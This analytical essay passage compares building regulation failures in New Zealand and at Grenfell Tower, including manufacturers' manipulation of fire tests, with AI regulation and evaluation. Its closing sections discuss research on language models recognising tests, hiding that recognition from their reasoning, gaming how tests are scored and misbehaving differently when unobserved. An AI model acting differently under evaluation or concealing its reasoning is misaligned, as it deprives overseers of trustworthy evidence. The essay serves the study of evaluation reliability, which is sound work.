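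May counts Vancouver among the places with "more prescriptive regulations" but does not describe what its code required of a wall. The description is plausible, since Canada did not reorganise its national model code around stated objectives until 2005. But a mostly prescriptive code can still contain a general clause about rain. If British Columbia's did, its rules on rain were closer to New Zealand's than the word "prescriptive" implies. The case shows that a broadly prescriptive code did not prevent mass leaks, but not that detailed rules about cladding would have failed.

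Vancouver's dates also count against May's belief that a prescriptive regime would have reacted sooner. Some of its leaking buildings were built in the early 1980s. The city tried revised guidelines from about 1993, and when those failed it imposed the moratorium in 1996. New Zealand took nine years from the start of its new code to the Hunn report. Neither regime reacted quickly, and New Zealand had Vancouver's experience to learn from.

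These facts make a strong case that checking matters more than whether a rule is prescriptive or outcome-based. Face-sealed walls failed under both kinds of code wherever nobody tested them as complete walls or inspected the flashings before the cladding went on. New Zealand's large housing companies worked under the same outcome-based code, and the Hunn inquiry found that their houses generally did not have these problems. But those companies used standard designs with a long record, in effect following their own prescriptive rules, so their success is also evidence for sticking to proven methods.

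A comparison within New Zealand's code supports the critics more. The same councils checked houses for structure and for resistance to rain, both under outcome-based requirements, and they did worse on rain, where they had less detailed guidance. The supporting documents for structure gave highly prescriptive solutions and detailed criteria for judging alternatives, while those for rain gave very little. People told the inquiry that the moisture provisions were so vague that staff avoided them and concentrated on structure. Structural engineers also had a stronger science and a profession of their own, so the detail of the guidance may not explain the whole difference.

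Hunn and colleagues found "not sufficient evidence" that the performance-based philosophy was "the culprit". They reported almost universal support for the new system in the building industry and no desire to return to detailed prescription. The industry had benefited from the flexibility, so its support is weak evidence that the system protected buyers. The inquiry recommended more prescriptive acceptable solutions for moisture and durability, but not a return to the old code. The final section of its report called for more regulatory control and a regulator with "teeth". According to Scoop's *Final Section of the "Hunn Report" released*, that section described many of the deficiencies in the legislation as "quite subtle".

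Mumford puts more of the blame on the form of the rule. Under the old by-laws, methods changed slowly and the trade learned from its mistakes. Easton recalls that building inspectors were typically retired builders who knew the work well. The new code allowed much bigger changes in method, and experience with old walls was a poor guide to new ones. In a thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010), Mumford argues that the switch to the new code displaced the institutions that had gathered this practical knowledge, and that nothing replaced them. Mumford notes in the article that the expert judgement councils now needed usually takes deliberate study as well as at least ten years of experience.

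If Mumford is right, the form of the rule and the quality of checking are compatible explanations, because an outcome-based rule allows larger departures from known practice and so needs better checkers than a prescriptive rule does. New Zealand adopted an outcome-based rule and weakened the checking in the name of lower costs.

### Regulation as an experiment

Mumford concludes that governments should treat a new regulatory regime as an experiment, because nobody can predict how it will work in every circumstance. That requires agreement in advance on what good performance looks like, prompt feedback from the field, and people who are able and willing to act on it. Mumford thinks a review of the 1991 regime in the mid-1990s would probably have praised its flexibility and support for innovation, and might also have found that the plans councils were approving lacked detail.

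Easton suggests that the designers of any rule ask a simpler question: what happens next if things go wrong? The 1991 code required cladding to last 15 years. If its designers had asked whom an owner could sue if the cladding fell off after 14 years, they would have seen that the builder might no longer exist.

The thesis also proposes treating individual novel technologies as explicit experiments. A regulator could, for example, allow a new face-sealed wall on only 200 houses at first, require moisture sensors in the frames, and open up some of the walls after three winters. Builders could use the design freely only if the frames were dry. If all 200 houses failed, repairs at PwC's average cost would come to about NZ$54 million, or half a percent of NZ$11.3 billion. Buyers would need to know they were taking part in a trial and have a guarantee that someone would pay for repairs.

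A trial like this could still miss the danger if the manufacturer sent its best installers or the three winters were mild. The bigger problem is that the defences disappeared one at a time. A trial that began in 1993 would probably have used treated frames, and the walls might have passed. When untreated timber came into use two years later, the result would no longer have applied, and somebody would have had to notice this and repeat the trial.

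Trials would also delay good designs. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* accepts that explicit experiments may be difficult. It concludes that if regulators cannot manage the risks of large technical steps, high-risk areas may have to return to incremental trial and error, which would still allow innovation, but more slowly.

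## Grenfell Tower and how its cladding was taken to comply

Councils in New Zealand approved leaky walls on weak evidence. At Grenfell Tower, a concrete block of flats in west London, the council certified the work without receiving any analysis of how the new outer wall would behave in a fire.

According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), the fire broke out in the kitchen of one flat at 12.54 a.m. on 14 June 2017, and the last survivor escaped just after 8 a.m. The fire killed 72 people, according to the UK government's response to the findings, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). The tower's concrete structure was almost impervious to fire, but the flames spread over the outside through cladding that contractors had added during a refurbishment.

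### What the refurbishment put on the walls

The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned the tower, and a tenant management organisation (TMO) ran it. The TMO was also the client for the refurbishment, which lasted from 2012 to 2016. Contractors fixed foam insulation boards to the concrete and hung metal panels in front of them, leaving a cavity between. Each panel had two thin sheets of aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. Early drawings had shown zinc panels, and the council's planning officers approved the change to aluminium composite in September 2014.

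The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found these panels primarily responsible for the rapid spread of the fire. The insulation, mostly Celotex RS5000 with some Kingspan boards, could also burn and contributed to the spread. The design also left out cavity barriers around the windows. These barriers close off the gap behind the panels so that fire cannot climb it unseen.

### Four ways to show that a wall complied

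Requirement B4(1) said the new wall had to resist the spread of fire "adequately". Approved Document B, the official compliance guidance, described two ways of doing this. The Building Control Alliance, which represents council and private inspectors, suggested a third in June 2014 and a fourth in July 2015.

| Route | What it required for a building with a storey 18 metres or more above ground | What happened at Grenfell |
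|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | An outer surface with a good fire rating, such as Class 0; insulation "of limited combustibility", meaning that it hardly burns; cavity barriers, including around windows | The insulation was combustible and the barriers around the windows were missing |
| Large-scale test | A BS 8414 fire test on the complete wall, with results that met the criteria in BR 135 | Nobody produced a test of this wall |
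| Desktop study | An expert report predicting, from existing test data, that the wall would meet the BR 135 criteria | Nobody commissioned one |
| Fire-engineering argument | A case based on the building as a whole, including its shape, the risk of ignition and anything that would limit the spread of fire | Nobody wrote one |

Neither the desktop study nor the fire-engineering argument appears in Approved Document B. At first the Alliance wanted desktop studies to come from an accredited testing body. In 2015 it began to accept them from any "suitably qualified fire specialist", without specifying the qualifications.

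Most witnesses who had worked on the design either thought the project had used the materials route or did not know which route it had used. Anyone using the materials route properly would have compared the foam insulation's data sheet with one paragraph of the guidance and found that the foam did not meet it.

### The panel that the guidance missed

The same comparison might not have ruled out the panels. Paragraph 12.6 of the guidance covered the "external surfaces" of walls, and an aluminium sheet can get a good surface rating whatever is behind it. Paragraph 12.7 limited the combustibility of any "insulation product, filler material (not including gaskets, sealants and similar) etc."

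After the fire, lawyers for some of the bereaved and survivors argued that the plastic core counted as "filler". The Inquiry disagreed, because it thought the word naturally meant material for plugging gaps and found no evidence that anyone in the industry had called a panel's core "filler" before the fire. The Inquiry's own building control expert, Beryl Menzies, read the guidance more strictly, as requiring every part of the wall to be of limited combustibility. The Building Control Alliance's note offers some support for that reading. In April 2017, two months before the fire, the Centre for Windows and Cladding Technology told its members that the industry was coming to interpret paragraph 12.7 more broadly and that standard aluminium composite panels did not satisfy it.

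If the Inquiry's reading is right, a careful designer could have followed the guidance with a wall that had mineral wool insulation, barriers around every window, and outer panels with plastic cores, provided that the panels' surface had the right rating. That wall would probably still have breached B4(1), because the cores would have carried fire past many flats whose residents had been told to stay inside. The guidance clearly excluded the insulation used at Grenfell, but it did not clearly exclude the panels, which contributed more to the fire.

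This is good evidence for a broad legal requirement, because B4(1) covered a danger that the detailed guidance missed. The guidance assumed that a fire would rarely spread beyond the flat where it started, which stopped being true when builders began wrapping concrete towers in combustible material. Apart from the Inquiry's experts, no witness seems to have recognised the effect of this change, not even those from the government department responsible for the guidance.

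Other industry documents were better, including a 2008 standard cited in the Grenfell project's own specification. The standard ruled out materials that "readily support combustion", and nobody applied its requirement that a composite panel show adequate fire performance as a whole, although this was the right test.

### The analysis that never came

The argument that the wall complied belonged in the fire safety strategy, a document explaining how the altered building would meet each fire requirement. The TMO hired Exova, a firm of fire engineers, to write the strategy.

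Exova produced the first version in October 2012 and gave external fire spread one sentence, stating that the changes would have "no adverse effect" and that "an analysis in a future issue of this report" would confirm this. The second and third versions, in October and November 2013, repeated the sentence, and Exova never produced a fourth.

None of the three versions mentioned the tower's new cladding. Terence Ashton, who wrote them, knew about the cladding but was waiting for the architect to send him the details, while the architect expected him to ask for whatever he needed. Ashton had no formal training in fire engineering and had never worked on the cladding of a high-rise building. Tony Pearson, the colleague who reviewed the second version, did not know that the project included cladding and assumed that Ashton would supply the analysis later. Exova billed 53 hours for its work on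 the main refurbishment.

The design team eventually asked questions that could have exposed the problem. In September 2014 the architect sent Ashton the data sheet for the Celotex insulation and asked whether its Class 0 rating meant that the windows did not need cavity barriers. Ashton correctly replied that some Class 0 products burn, but he did not open the data sheet, so he did not point out that this one was unsuitable. He later testified that he had not wanted to do hours of unpaid work.

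Exova came closest to making an argument about the wall in March 2015, when the architect asked what should block the cavity at each floor. Pearson reasoned that large flames from a window would make the cladding fail and fall away, exposing the cavity and ending the danger of hidden fire. He had not checked what the panels were made of. Ashton gave the architect similar advice, believing the panels were zinc, which does not burn.

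### Whose job it was

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding firm each assumed that someone else was responsible for fire safety.

The architect, Studio E, was the lead designer, so it had to coordinate the specialists' work and decide on the materials. Instead it treated each specialist as solely responsible for its own work, assumed that the work was sound, and never pressed Exova to finish the strategy. Studio E had no significant experience of cladding high-rise homes, and one of its architects had admitted at the outset that the practice was "a little green on process and technicality".

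Rydon, the main contractor, took over in 2014 under a contract that included the third version of Exova's fire strategy. Minutes of meetings from April to October that year show that Rydon intended to appoint Exova as its own fire consultant. By November the item was no longer in the minutes, and Rydon did not tell the client or the architect that it had dropped the idea. One of its managers later said that Exova had already written a strategy and that Studio E had to make sure it was complete. Another said that Rydon relied on building control to raise such concerns.

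Harley, the cladding subcontractor, also relied on others. Exova had assumed that designers knew the rules for external walls and would choose suitable materials. Artelia, the client's agent, was supposed to spot unfinished work. Its representative had noticed that the strategy was incomplete and assumed that Rydon would finish it, yet Artelia's minutes for April 2014 recorded the strategy as complete.

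Exova's unfinished fire safety strategy may have been worse than none. The Inquiry found that Exova's mere involvement gave the client and the design team a false sense of security. If the project had had no fire engineer, somebody might have noticed the gap.

### What the council's surveyor did not ask for

Building control was the last chance to catch the error. The law required anyone planning work on a building like Grenfell Tower to give the council full plans "demonstrating" that the work would comply, and the council could reject defective plans.

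The application for Grenfell reached the council in August 2014, after demolition work had begun. The supporting drawings arrived seven weeks later. Some were out of date and still showed zinc panels, and none identified the type of panel or insulation. The application also included the third version of Exova's fire safety strategy, in which the firm promised a later analysis.

John Hoban, the senior surveyor in charge, later accepted that he should have rejected the application. He explained that he had been trying to "work with" the applicant. In November he told the architect that a decision notice would follow, but there is no evidence that the council ever sent one. Hoban said he had approved the plans on condition that the façade comply with the section of Approved Document B on external walls. No record of any condition survives. Even if he did set this one, it would only have required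 the builders to follow the guidance, not to show that they had done so or that the wall met B4(1).

Hoban had read the second version of the strategy and knew what it said about external fire, but he did not ask for the missing analysis. He trusted Exova and Studio E because he had worked with them on a neighbouring project. Someone, probably from Harley, had also told him that the same cladding was on other tall buildings. He accepted the manufacturer's statement that the insulation was suitable for tall buildings and had passed the large-scale test, but did not check whether the tested wall was the same as the one at Grenfell. He told the Inquiry that he had also looked at the certificate for the panels, but the Inquiry did not find this recollection reliable.

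Inexperience and a heavy workload made it harder for Hoban to do his job well. Grenfell was his first project involving new cladding on a high-rise block of flats. He had not read BR 135 and did not know about the Building Control Alliance's note, although the Alliance wrote its notes for people in his job. The council had cut his department's staff substantially in 2013, and Hoban recalled overseeing 120 to 130 projects. He came in at weekends and asked for help in 2015, but his suggestions for reducing his workload led to no change. He did not visit the site between mid-May and mid-August 2015, while contractors were installing the cladding. In July 2016 he had the council issue a completion certificate, which he now accepts it should not have done.

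The council did have one qualified fire engineer, Paul Hanson, who advised on escape routes and access for firefighters. In November 2014 he reported that the council could not approve the plans because they did not give the extraction rate of the smoke ventilation system. Hanson was applying functional requirements about as open as B4(1) to the same project and applicants, but nobody with his training examined the cladding. This suggests that the checker's expertise mattered more than the wording of the rule.

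Hoban approved the plans despite Hanson's advice. The council later accepted the smoke system without giving reasons. The system's designers had used a generic figure for air leaks instead of studying the building, and had chosen dampers (flaps that seal the smoke shafts) without test evidence that they would protect the escape routes. Having a qualified checker led the council to ask better questions, but the council still made poor decisions.

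### The verdict on functional requirements

The Inquiry found a tension between law that states a broad result and guidance that reads like a list of instructions. It concluded that functional requirements are not in themselves unsatisfactory, and mainly blamed the guidance and the way people used it. Many in the industry wrongly believed that a panel with a Class 0 surface was safe on any building, and that a wall which met the BR 135 criteria in a test was bound to satisfy B4(1). Nobody seems to have checked whether the spread of flame allowed under those criteria was compatible with telling residents to stay put.

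The Inquiry wanted guidance cautious enough that designers who followed it could be highly confident of complying with the law. It also wanted each section to warn clearly that following the guidance might not be enough. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) still listed the recommendation for that warning as "in progress", almost nine years after the fire.

The verdict carries weight because the Inquiry heard evidence and submissions on 312 days. However, the Inquiry had no similar project under prescriptive rules to compare with Grenfell. It can show that the functional requirement did not make the failure inevitable, but not how often such requirements lead to failures like this one.

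### A missing argument

At Grenfell, nobody submitted any argument about the wall as a whole. People relied on the guidance, on product ratings and certificates, and on one another's involvement. This differs from the problem that critics of outcome-based rules worry about, which is that firms will submit weak arguments.

On one reading, Grenfell shows what happens to an open requirement when competence is low. Professionals who could not work from the word "adequately" turned to the guidance, and then to ratings such as Class 0, which were easier to check but measured something other than what the requirement covered. Other tall buildings had the same kinds of panel and foam, so the problem went beyond one careless team. A flat ban on combustible materials would have been much easier for an overworked surveyor to apply.

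Such a ban would probably have prevented the disaster if somebody had enforced it. Officials had good reason to impose one long before, because panels of this kind burned violently in a government test in 2001. But the guidance already contained a specific limit on combustible insulation, and everyone involved overlooked it. That limit was optional, and the manufacturer's claim to have passed a large-scale test seemed to offer a way around it. A mandatory ban would have removed that option, but it would still have depended on someone reading the data sheet.

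On the other reading, the open requirement was sound but nobody had to defend the wall in writing. Suppose the TMO had needed to submit a short safety case before work began:

- **Claim.** A fire in one flat will not spread over the outside wall to flats whose residents have been told to stay inside.
- **Argument.** Flames from a window will not set the panels alight, or the panels will not carry the fire any further.
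- **Evidence.** A large-scale test of this wall, with these panels, this insulation and these barriers.

Nobody could have written this honestly without finding out what was inside the panels.

But a duty to write something down would not have been enough. The law already required plans that demonstrated compliance, and the building contract and the application to the council both included Exova's promise of a future analysis, which showed that the work was still to be done. The client's agent, the contractor, the architect and the surveyor could all have read it, much as officials could have counted the open risks in the Nimrod safety case. If someone had forced Exova to finish the analysis, it might have produced a weak argument that the zinc panels would fall away harmlessly.

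The work also went ahead despite the missing analysis. John Allen, who managed the council's building control department, saw little point in rejecting an incomplete application because the builders could carry on regardless. Requiring an argument for compliance could have exposed the problem in time only if contractors had to wait for someone to accept it, and that person knew that an aluminium panel can have a plastic core.

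Both readings therefore depend on competence, though to different degrees. A ban requires expertise once, when officials write it, and then a careful inspector on each project, whereas a written argument requires a competent author and a competent reader every time. The ban is the safer choice when a danger is well understood, as that of polyethylene cores was by 2014. A general requirement such as B4(1) is still necessary for dangers that the ban's drafters have not thought of.

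### Whether the EU's Code of Practice could go the same way

Companies could come to treat the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as definitive, as English builders treated Approved Document B. The Commission's enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so a compliance officer will find it easier to check that the company has done what the Code lists than to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Code's statement that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance may not help much, because following Approved Document B was never conclusive proof either.

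The important difference is that signatories must give the AI Office a written justification that sets out their reasons and when those reasons would stop holding. A builder could meet Class 0 without thinking about how a fire would spread. If Approved Document B had included a similar statement of its limits, readers might have realised that its guidance on external walls assumed a concrete tower.

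The justifications for compliance are more likely to decay. Suppose the AI Office accepts one company's report on a model that could help a novice make a virus, and the report relies on filters that blocked 99% of a standard set of dangerous requests. Other companies would have good reason to use the same test and quote the same percentage. After a few years, staff at the companies and the AI Office might treat 99% as the legal standard, even though attackers had since found methods that the test did not include. The percentage would then be like Class 0, a real measurement that no longer shows whether the safety requirement is met.

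The AI Office could guard against this by asking each company why its evidence suits this particular model, even when it has accepted the same evidence before. It could also treat any promise of later analysis as a gap in the report. Exova's one sentence on external fire would have counted as such a gap. But the Code has no approval step, so a company could release its model before completing the promised analysis, as the builders at Grenfell carried on without theirs.

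## Whether passing a test shows that a product is safe

At Grenfell Tower, the council's surveyor accepted a manufacturer's statement that its insulation had passed a large-scale fire test. The insulation had been part of a wall that passed, but the manufacturer concealed from buyers that the wall also contained extra fire-resistant boards.

A dangerous product can pass a test because the test does not measure the outcome that matters, or because somebody has manipulated the test or its results. A regulator can replace a badly chosen test with a better one, but manipulation can defeat even a good test. Preventing manipulation requires control over the samples, the set-up and the records.

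### What the fire tests measured

Class 0, the surface rating in Approved Document B, was based on two laboratory tests, Parts 6 and 7 of British Standard 476. A product with several layers qualified if its surface met the criteria. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry reports that Reynobond 160 PE, a forerunner of the Grenfell panels with a similar polyethylene core, did well enough in a January 1997 test for Class 0. The rating reflected how the aluminium surface behaved in the laboratory tests and did not show what would happen when a large fire reached the polyethylene core.

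The BS 8414 test resembles a real fire much more closely. Technicians build a complete cladding system on a tall rig, light a fire at the bottom and record temperatures at set heights. The cladding is fixed to masonry in Part 1 of the standard and to a steel frame in Part 2. One of the pass criteria in BR 135 is a limit of 600°C at an upper row of sensors, called level 2.

The Inquiry pointed out that a wall could meet these criteria and still breach B4(1). BR 135 applies the same limits to every building, but compliance with B4(1) depends on the building's height, use and position. Suppose a wall reaches 550°C at level 2 and passes. That much fire spread might be acceptable on an office block that everyone can leave within minutes, but not on a tower with a "stay put" policy.

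A pass also covers only the wall the laboratory tested, with the same components in the same arrangement. If a builder replaces a cement outer board with an aluminium and plastic panel, the result no longer applies. An insulation board therefore could not "pass BS 8414" on its own, although manufacturers sold boards as if it could.

The table also includes the European single burning item test, which produced the rating that Arconic used to sell the Grenfell panels.

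| Test | What the laboratory burns | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (BS 476 Parts 6 and 7) | A sample of the product | Whether the layers under the surface will feed a large fire |
| Single burning item test (EN 13823) | At least three specimens, fixed as builders would fix them | How the product behaves when builders fix it another way |
| BS 8414, judged by BR 135 | A complete wall on a tall rig | How any other wall behaves, and whether this one is safe enough for a particular building |

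### How three manufacturers got the results they wanted

In May 2005 Kingspan tested K15, its combustible foam insulation, behind non-combustible cement-based boards that nobody would install on a real building. It hoped the laboratory would accept these boards as representative of all non-combustible cladding and support the use of K15 behind any of it. The wall appeared to meet the BR 135 criteria, but the laboratory would not issue a report that broad. Kingspan still told customers that K15 was suitable for tall buildings.

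In 2006 Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and how it was made, and began using foil facings with small holes. The foil's supplier had warned that gases from the burning foam could escape through the holes and ignite. In December 2007 a wall containing the new K15 burned so fiercely that laboratory staff stopped the test early because they feared the building would catch fire. Ivor Meredith, who worked on Kingspan's fire tests, described a "raging inferno" in a report to his managers. Three more walls with the new foam failed in 2008.

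Kingspan kept using the 2005 test to sell the new foam, and did not withdraw the test report until October 2020. The Inquiry found that this was deliberate. Kingspan did not even tell its sister company, Kingspan Off-Site, that the 2005 wall had contained the old foam, although Kingspan Off-Site had jointly sponsored two of the failed tests.

Kingspan also advertised K15 as Class 0 after testing only the foil, attached to a non-combustible board. It argued that Approved Document B allowed this because the guidance referred to the "surface" of a composite product. The Inquiry called that reading "over-literal, artificial" and noted that the test standard was meant for whole products. The guidance's loose wording made the manipulation easier.

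Celotex, a competitor, saw what Kingspan was doing and considered copying it. In November 2013 its staff estimated that a wall containing Celotex foam had a below 50% chance of passing BS 8414 with aluminium composite panels, an 80% chance with panels that hardly burn and a 90% chance with cement boards. The foam was the same in each case, so Celotex could improve its chance of passing just by choosing different cladding.

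Celotex chose the panels that hardly burn, but the wall failed its first test in February 2014, when flames rose over the top of the rig after 26 minutes. For a second test in May, Celotex used thicker cladding, 12 mm instead of 8 mm, and narrowed the gaps between the panels. It also added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at level 2 and at the top of the rig, where heat or flames could make the wall fail. Thinner cladding covered the boards so that the surface looked almost continuous.

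The wall passed, and a presentation to senior managers mentioned the added boards. According to Jonathan Roper, who ran the project, a manager then asked him for a version "for general business use" that left out both the boards and the February failure. Celotex sold the foam for tall buildings as RS5000, and contractors put it on Grenfell Tower. The trade magazine Building reports that Celotex has admitted "unacceptable conduct" in its marketing but denies that this influenced the choice of RS5000 for the tower. Even if Celotex is right, the test misled buyers about the foam.

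Arconic mainly withheld results. Builders could rivet its Reynobond 55 PE panels flat to a frame, or fold them into shallow trays called cassettes and hang them on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panels achieved European Class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat, and it could not rate them.

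For years Arconic told buyers that the panels were Class B in either form. Its technical manager, Claude Wehrle, wrote in 2010 that the cassettes' failure to reach Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". The cassettes failed again in 2011 and then got Class E in a different, smaller test. Arconic did not give these results to the British body that certified the panels, and cassettes were later installed on Grenfell Tower.

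Even the good result for riveted panels was doubtful. Wehrle wrote in 2016 that Arconic had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass, and riveted panels failed to reach Class B in later tests.

### What hidden failures do to the odds

Wehrle told the Inquiry that Arconic had regarded the first cassette result as a fluke. The Inquiry replied that a company that really believed this had every reason to repeat the test. A firm can also make the opposite mistake by repeating a test until the product passes and treating only the pass as real. It does not need to rig the test, because the product will eventually pass by chance.

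Suppose an unsafe product has a 10% chance of passing a test each time it takes it. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

To see what a buyer can infer from a pass, suppose also that 200 out of 1,000 products are unsafe and that the 800 safe ones pass 95% of the time.

| What the buyer knows | Unsafe products with this result | Safe products with this result | Chance that such a product is unsafe |
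|---|---|---|---|
| It passed its only test | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| It passed at least one of ten tests | 130 | 800 | 14% |
| It passed one test and failed another | 36 | 76 | 32% |
| It passed both of two tests | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |

A buyer who sees one certificate will assume that the first row applies. If the manufacturer has hidden up to nine failures, the second row applies and the risk is more than five times as high, even though every document the buyer has seen may be accurate.

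The third row is closest to Celotex's record. Disclosing the February failure would have raised the buyer's estimate of the risk from 2.6% to 32% and given the buyer good reason to ask what had changed between the tests. This supports making manufacturers disclose their full test histories, as the Inquiry recommended.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts are often related. If an unsafe product fails for the same reason every time, repeating the test helps the manufacturer little. A manufacturer that learns from each failure and adjusts the rig, as Celotex did, improves its chances faster than calculated.

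### What AI evaluations measure

AI developers and outside testers run evaluations to find out what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Many of these tests measure a proxy for harm, because measuring the harm itself would be dangerous or illegal. For example, testers can't let novices make a virus to find out whether a model helps them do it.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for evaluating open-source models, estimates a model's dangerous capabilities by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it responds to by its accuracy on harmless ones. If a model responded to 90% of the dangerous questions and got 70% of the harmless ones right, its score would be 63%. But if only half of its responses to the dangerous questions were right, the true figure would be 45%. The paper acknowledges that the score is only a proxy and may be too high for this reason. A proxy could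 also be too low, for example if a model did badly in a written biology exam but was good at finding faults in photographs of an experiment.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A cladding manufacturer wants its wall to pass the test, but a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous wants the model to fail at the task, so the easiest way to get a misleading result is to make little effort. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, a tester who tries once will see it fail 90% of the time, while a criminal who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

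*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of letting models use far more tokens (chunks of text) than testers usually allow and submit many answers to each task. The team, most of whom are at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Increasing it from 64,000 to 5 million raised scores on a broad test of expert knowledge by 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models. The larger budgets added less than two points on two software engineering benchmarks and one medical benchmark, so standard tests do not always give models too few tokens.

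The result most relevant to safety is that all ten models tested on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this unusually high limit was too low to measure their full ability. However, the models received an automatic signal when they succeeded. That is realistic for hacking, where an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but less so for biology, where a novice may not know which step went wrong.

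*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers drew those abilities out. The equivalent in building would be reporting that a foam passed a test without describing the wall around it.

The model people use may also differ from the one testers saw. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. An accurate report on the older checkpoint would have understated what the newer one could do, even though both had the same name. Unlike Kingspan, Anthropic gave the new version to the testers.

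A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing the model. A test of the virus model with its filters on would not show how it behaves with them off. Anthropic's contractors used some of the company's models with the filters off for eleven months.

### Models that recognise a test

A wall behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but some manufacturers programmed their diesel engines to pollute less under test conditions. Language models can often tell a test from real use even when nobody has deliberately trained them to.

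*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. On its scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, Opus 4.6 would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the commercial models, each company's newest scored highest.

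This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act differently if they do. Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but models do not always write down that they have recognised a test.

Figures from the AI Security Institute show how misleading a lack of such remarks can be. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the institute's comparison of two Claude models:

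| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was much better at identifying tests, but anyone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that it was less aware of them.

Researchers have looked for signs of test awareness in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it studied, a simple statistical tool could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts by the activity they produced. But a model could process the two kinds of prompt differently without recognizing that one of them was a test.

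Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, so that they could check its conclusions. They also trained it to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods on its internal activity, without using the sign's meaning. None consistently did better than chance at predicting when the sign would appear. The model was artificial and relied on obvious cues. It added the sign to nearly all its answers to one set of exam-style questions, but to only 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. The researchers consider this setting easier than a real one, which makes the failure discouraging.

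The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues which found that a model's statements about being tested had little effect on what it did.

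These findings are compatible because Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed written remarks, which may leave the underlying recognition in place, whereas Anthropic changed the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a test might lead a model to behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Models may also try to learn how a test is scored. METR found in August 2026 that this seemed to be the main motivation of AI agents in one evaluation.

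Whether the virus model can recognize a test matters most when the developer relies on the model's own restraint or lack of ability. It matters less when the developer relies on a filter that runs as separate software, because the filter checks text the same way in a test as in real use.

### Whether repeated, unannounced and outside tests would help

Defenders of testing can reply that a regulator could prevent much of this by requiring repeated tests, hiding them from the firm or the model, and having outsiders run them. Some evidence supports each of these measures, though none would be enough alone.

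Repeating a test works if everyone agrees on the number of attempts in advance and reports them all. In the earlier calculation, requiring two passes out of two cut the risk that an approved product was unsafe from 2.6% to 0.3%, but it also raised the share of safe products that failed from 5% to almost 10%. The European fire test had a rule of this kind. The laboratory averaged the results of three specimens, and if the average was too poor, it could test two more and discard the best and worst of the five. When McFadyen and colleagues compared which tasks different models could solve, they guarded against luck by counting a task only if the model had solved it in at least two separate attempts.

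But repeating a test cannot correct it if it measures the wrong thing. For example, a panel with an aluminium surface and a plastic core might earn Class 0 every time.

Outside testers can find what a firm has missed or hidden. The figures on Claude's recognition of tests came from a government institute, and road tests by university researchers exposed Volkswagen. However, an outside laboratory also tested Celotex's walls, and the Inquiry concluded that the technician in charge knew about the added boards. Using an outside laboratory adds little if the firm chooses the sample and designs the set-up. A stricter tester would buy the foam from a builders' merchant and copy the wall from the drawings of a real project. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model through an ordinary customer account, with the filters customers get, as well as through the developer's special access.

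Kingspan's change of foam would have been harder to hide if the tester had bought the product without warning and burned what the company was then selling. Surprise is harder to achieve with AI, because the model can recognise a test from its content even when the developer doesn't know that a customer is a tester. The questions have to look like ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* measures how easily models recognise each benchmark as a test, so testers could use it to find the most obvious ones and rewrite or drop them.

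Testers with access to a model's internal activity may be able to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to write code in a distinctive style only when it detected that it was being evaluated. When they shifted its internal activity towards the pattern associated with real use, the model used that style less often. This is promising, but Hua and colleagues had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. With an ordinary model, testers would not know which behaviours change when it detects a test.

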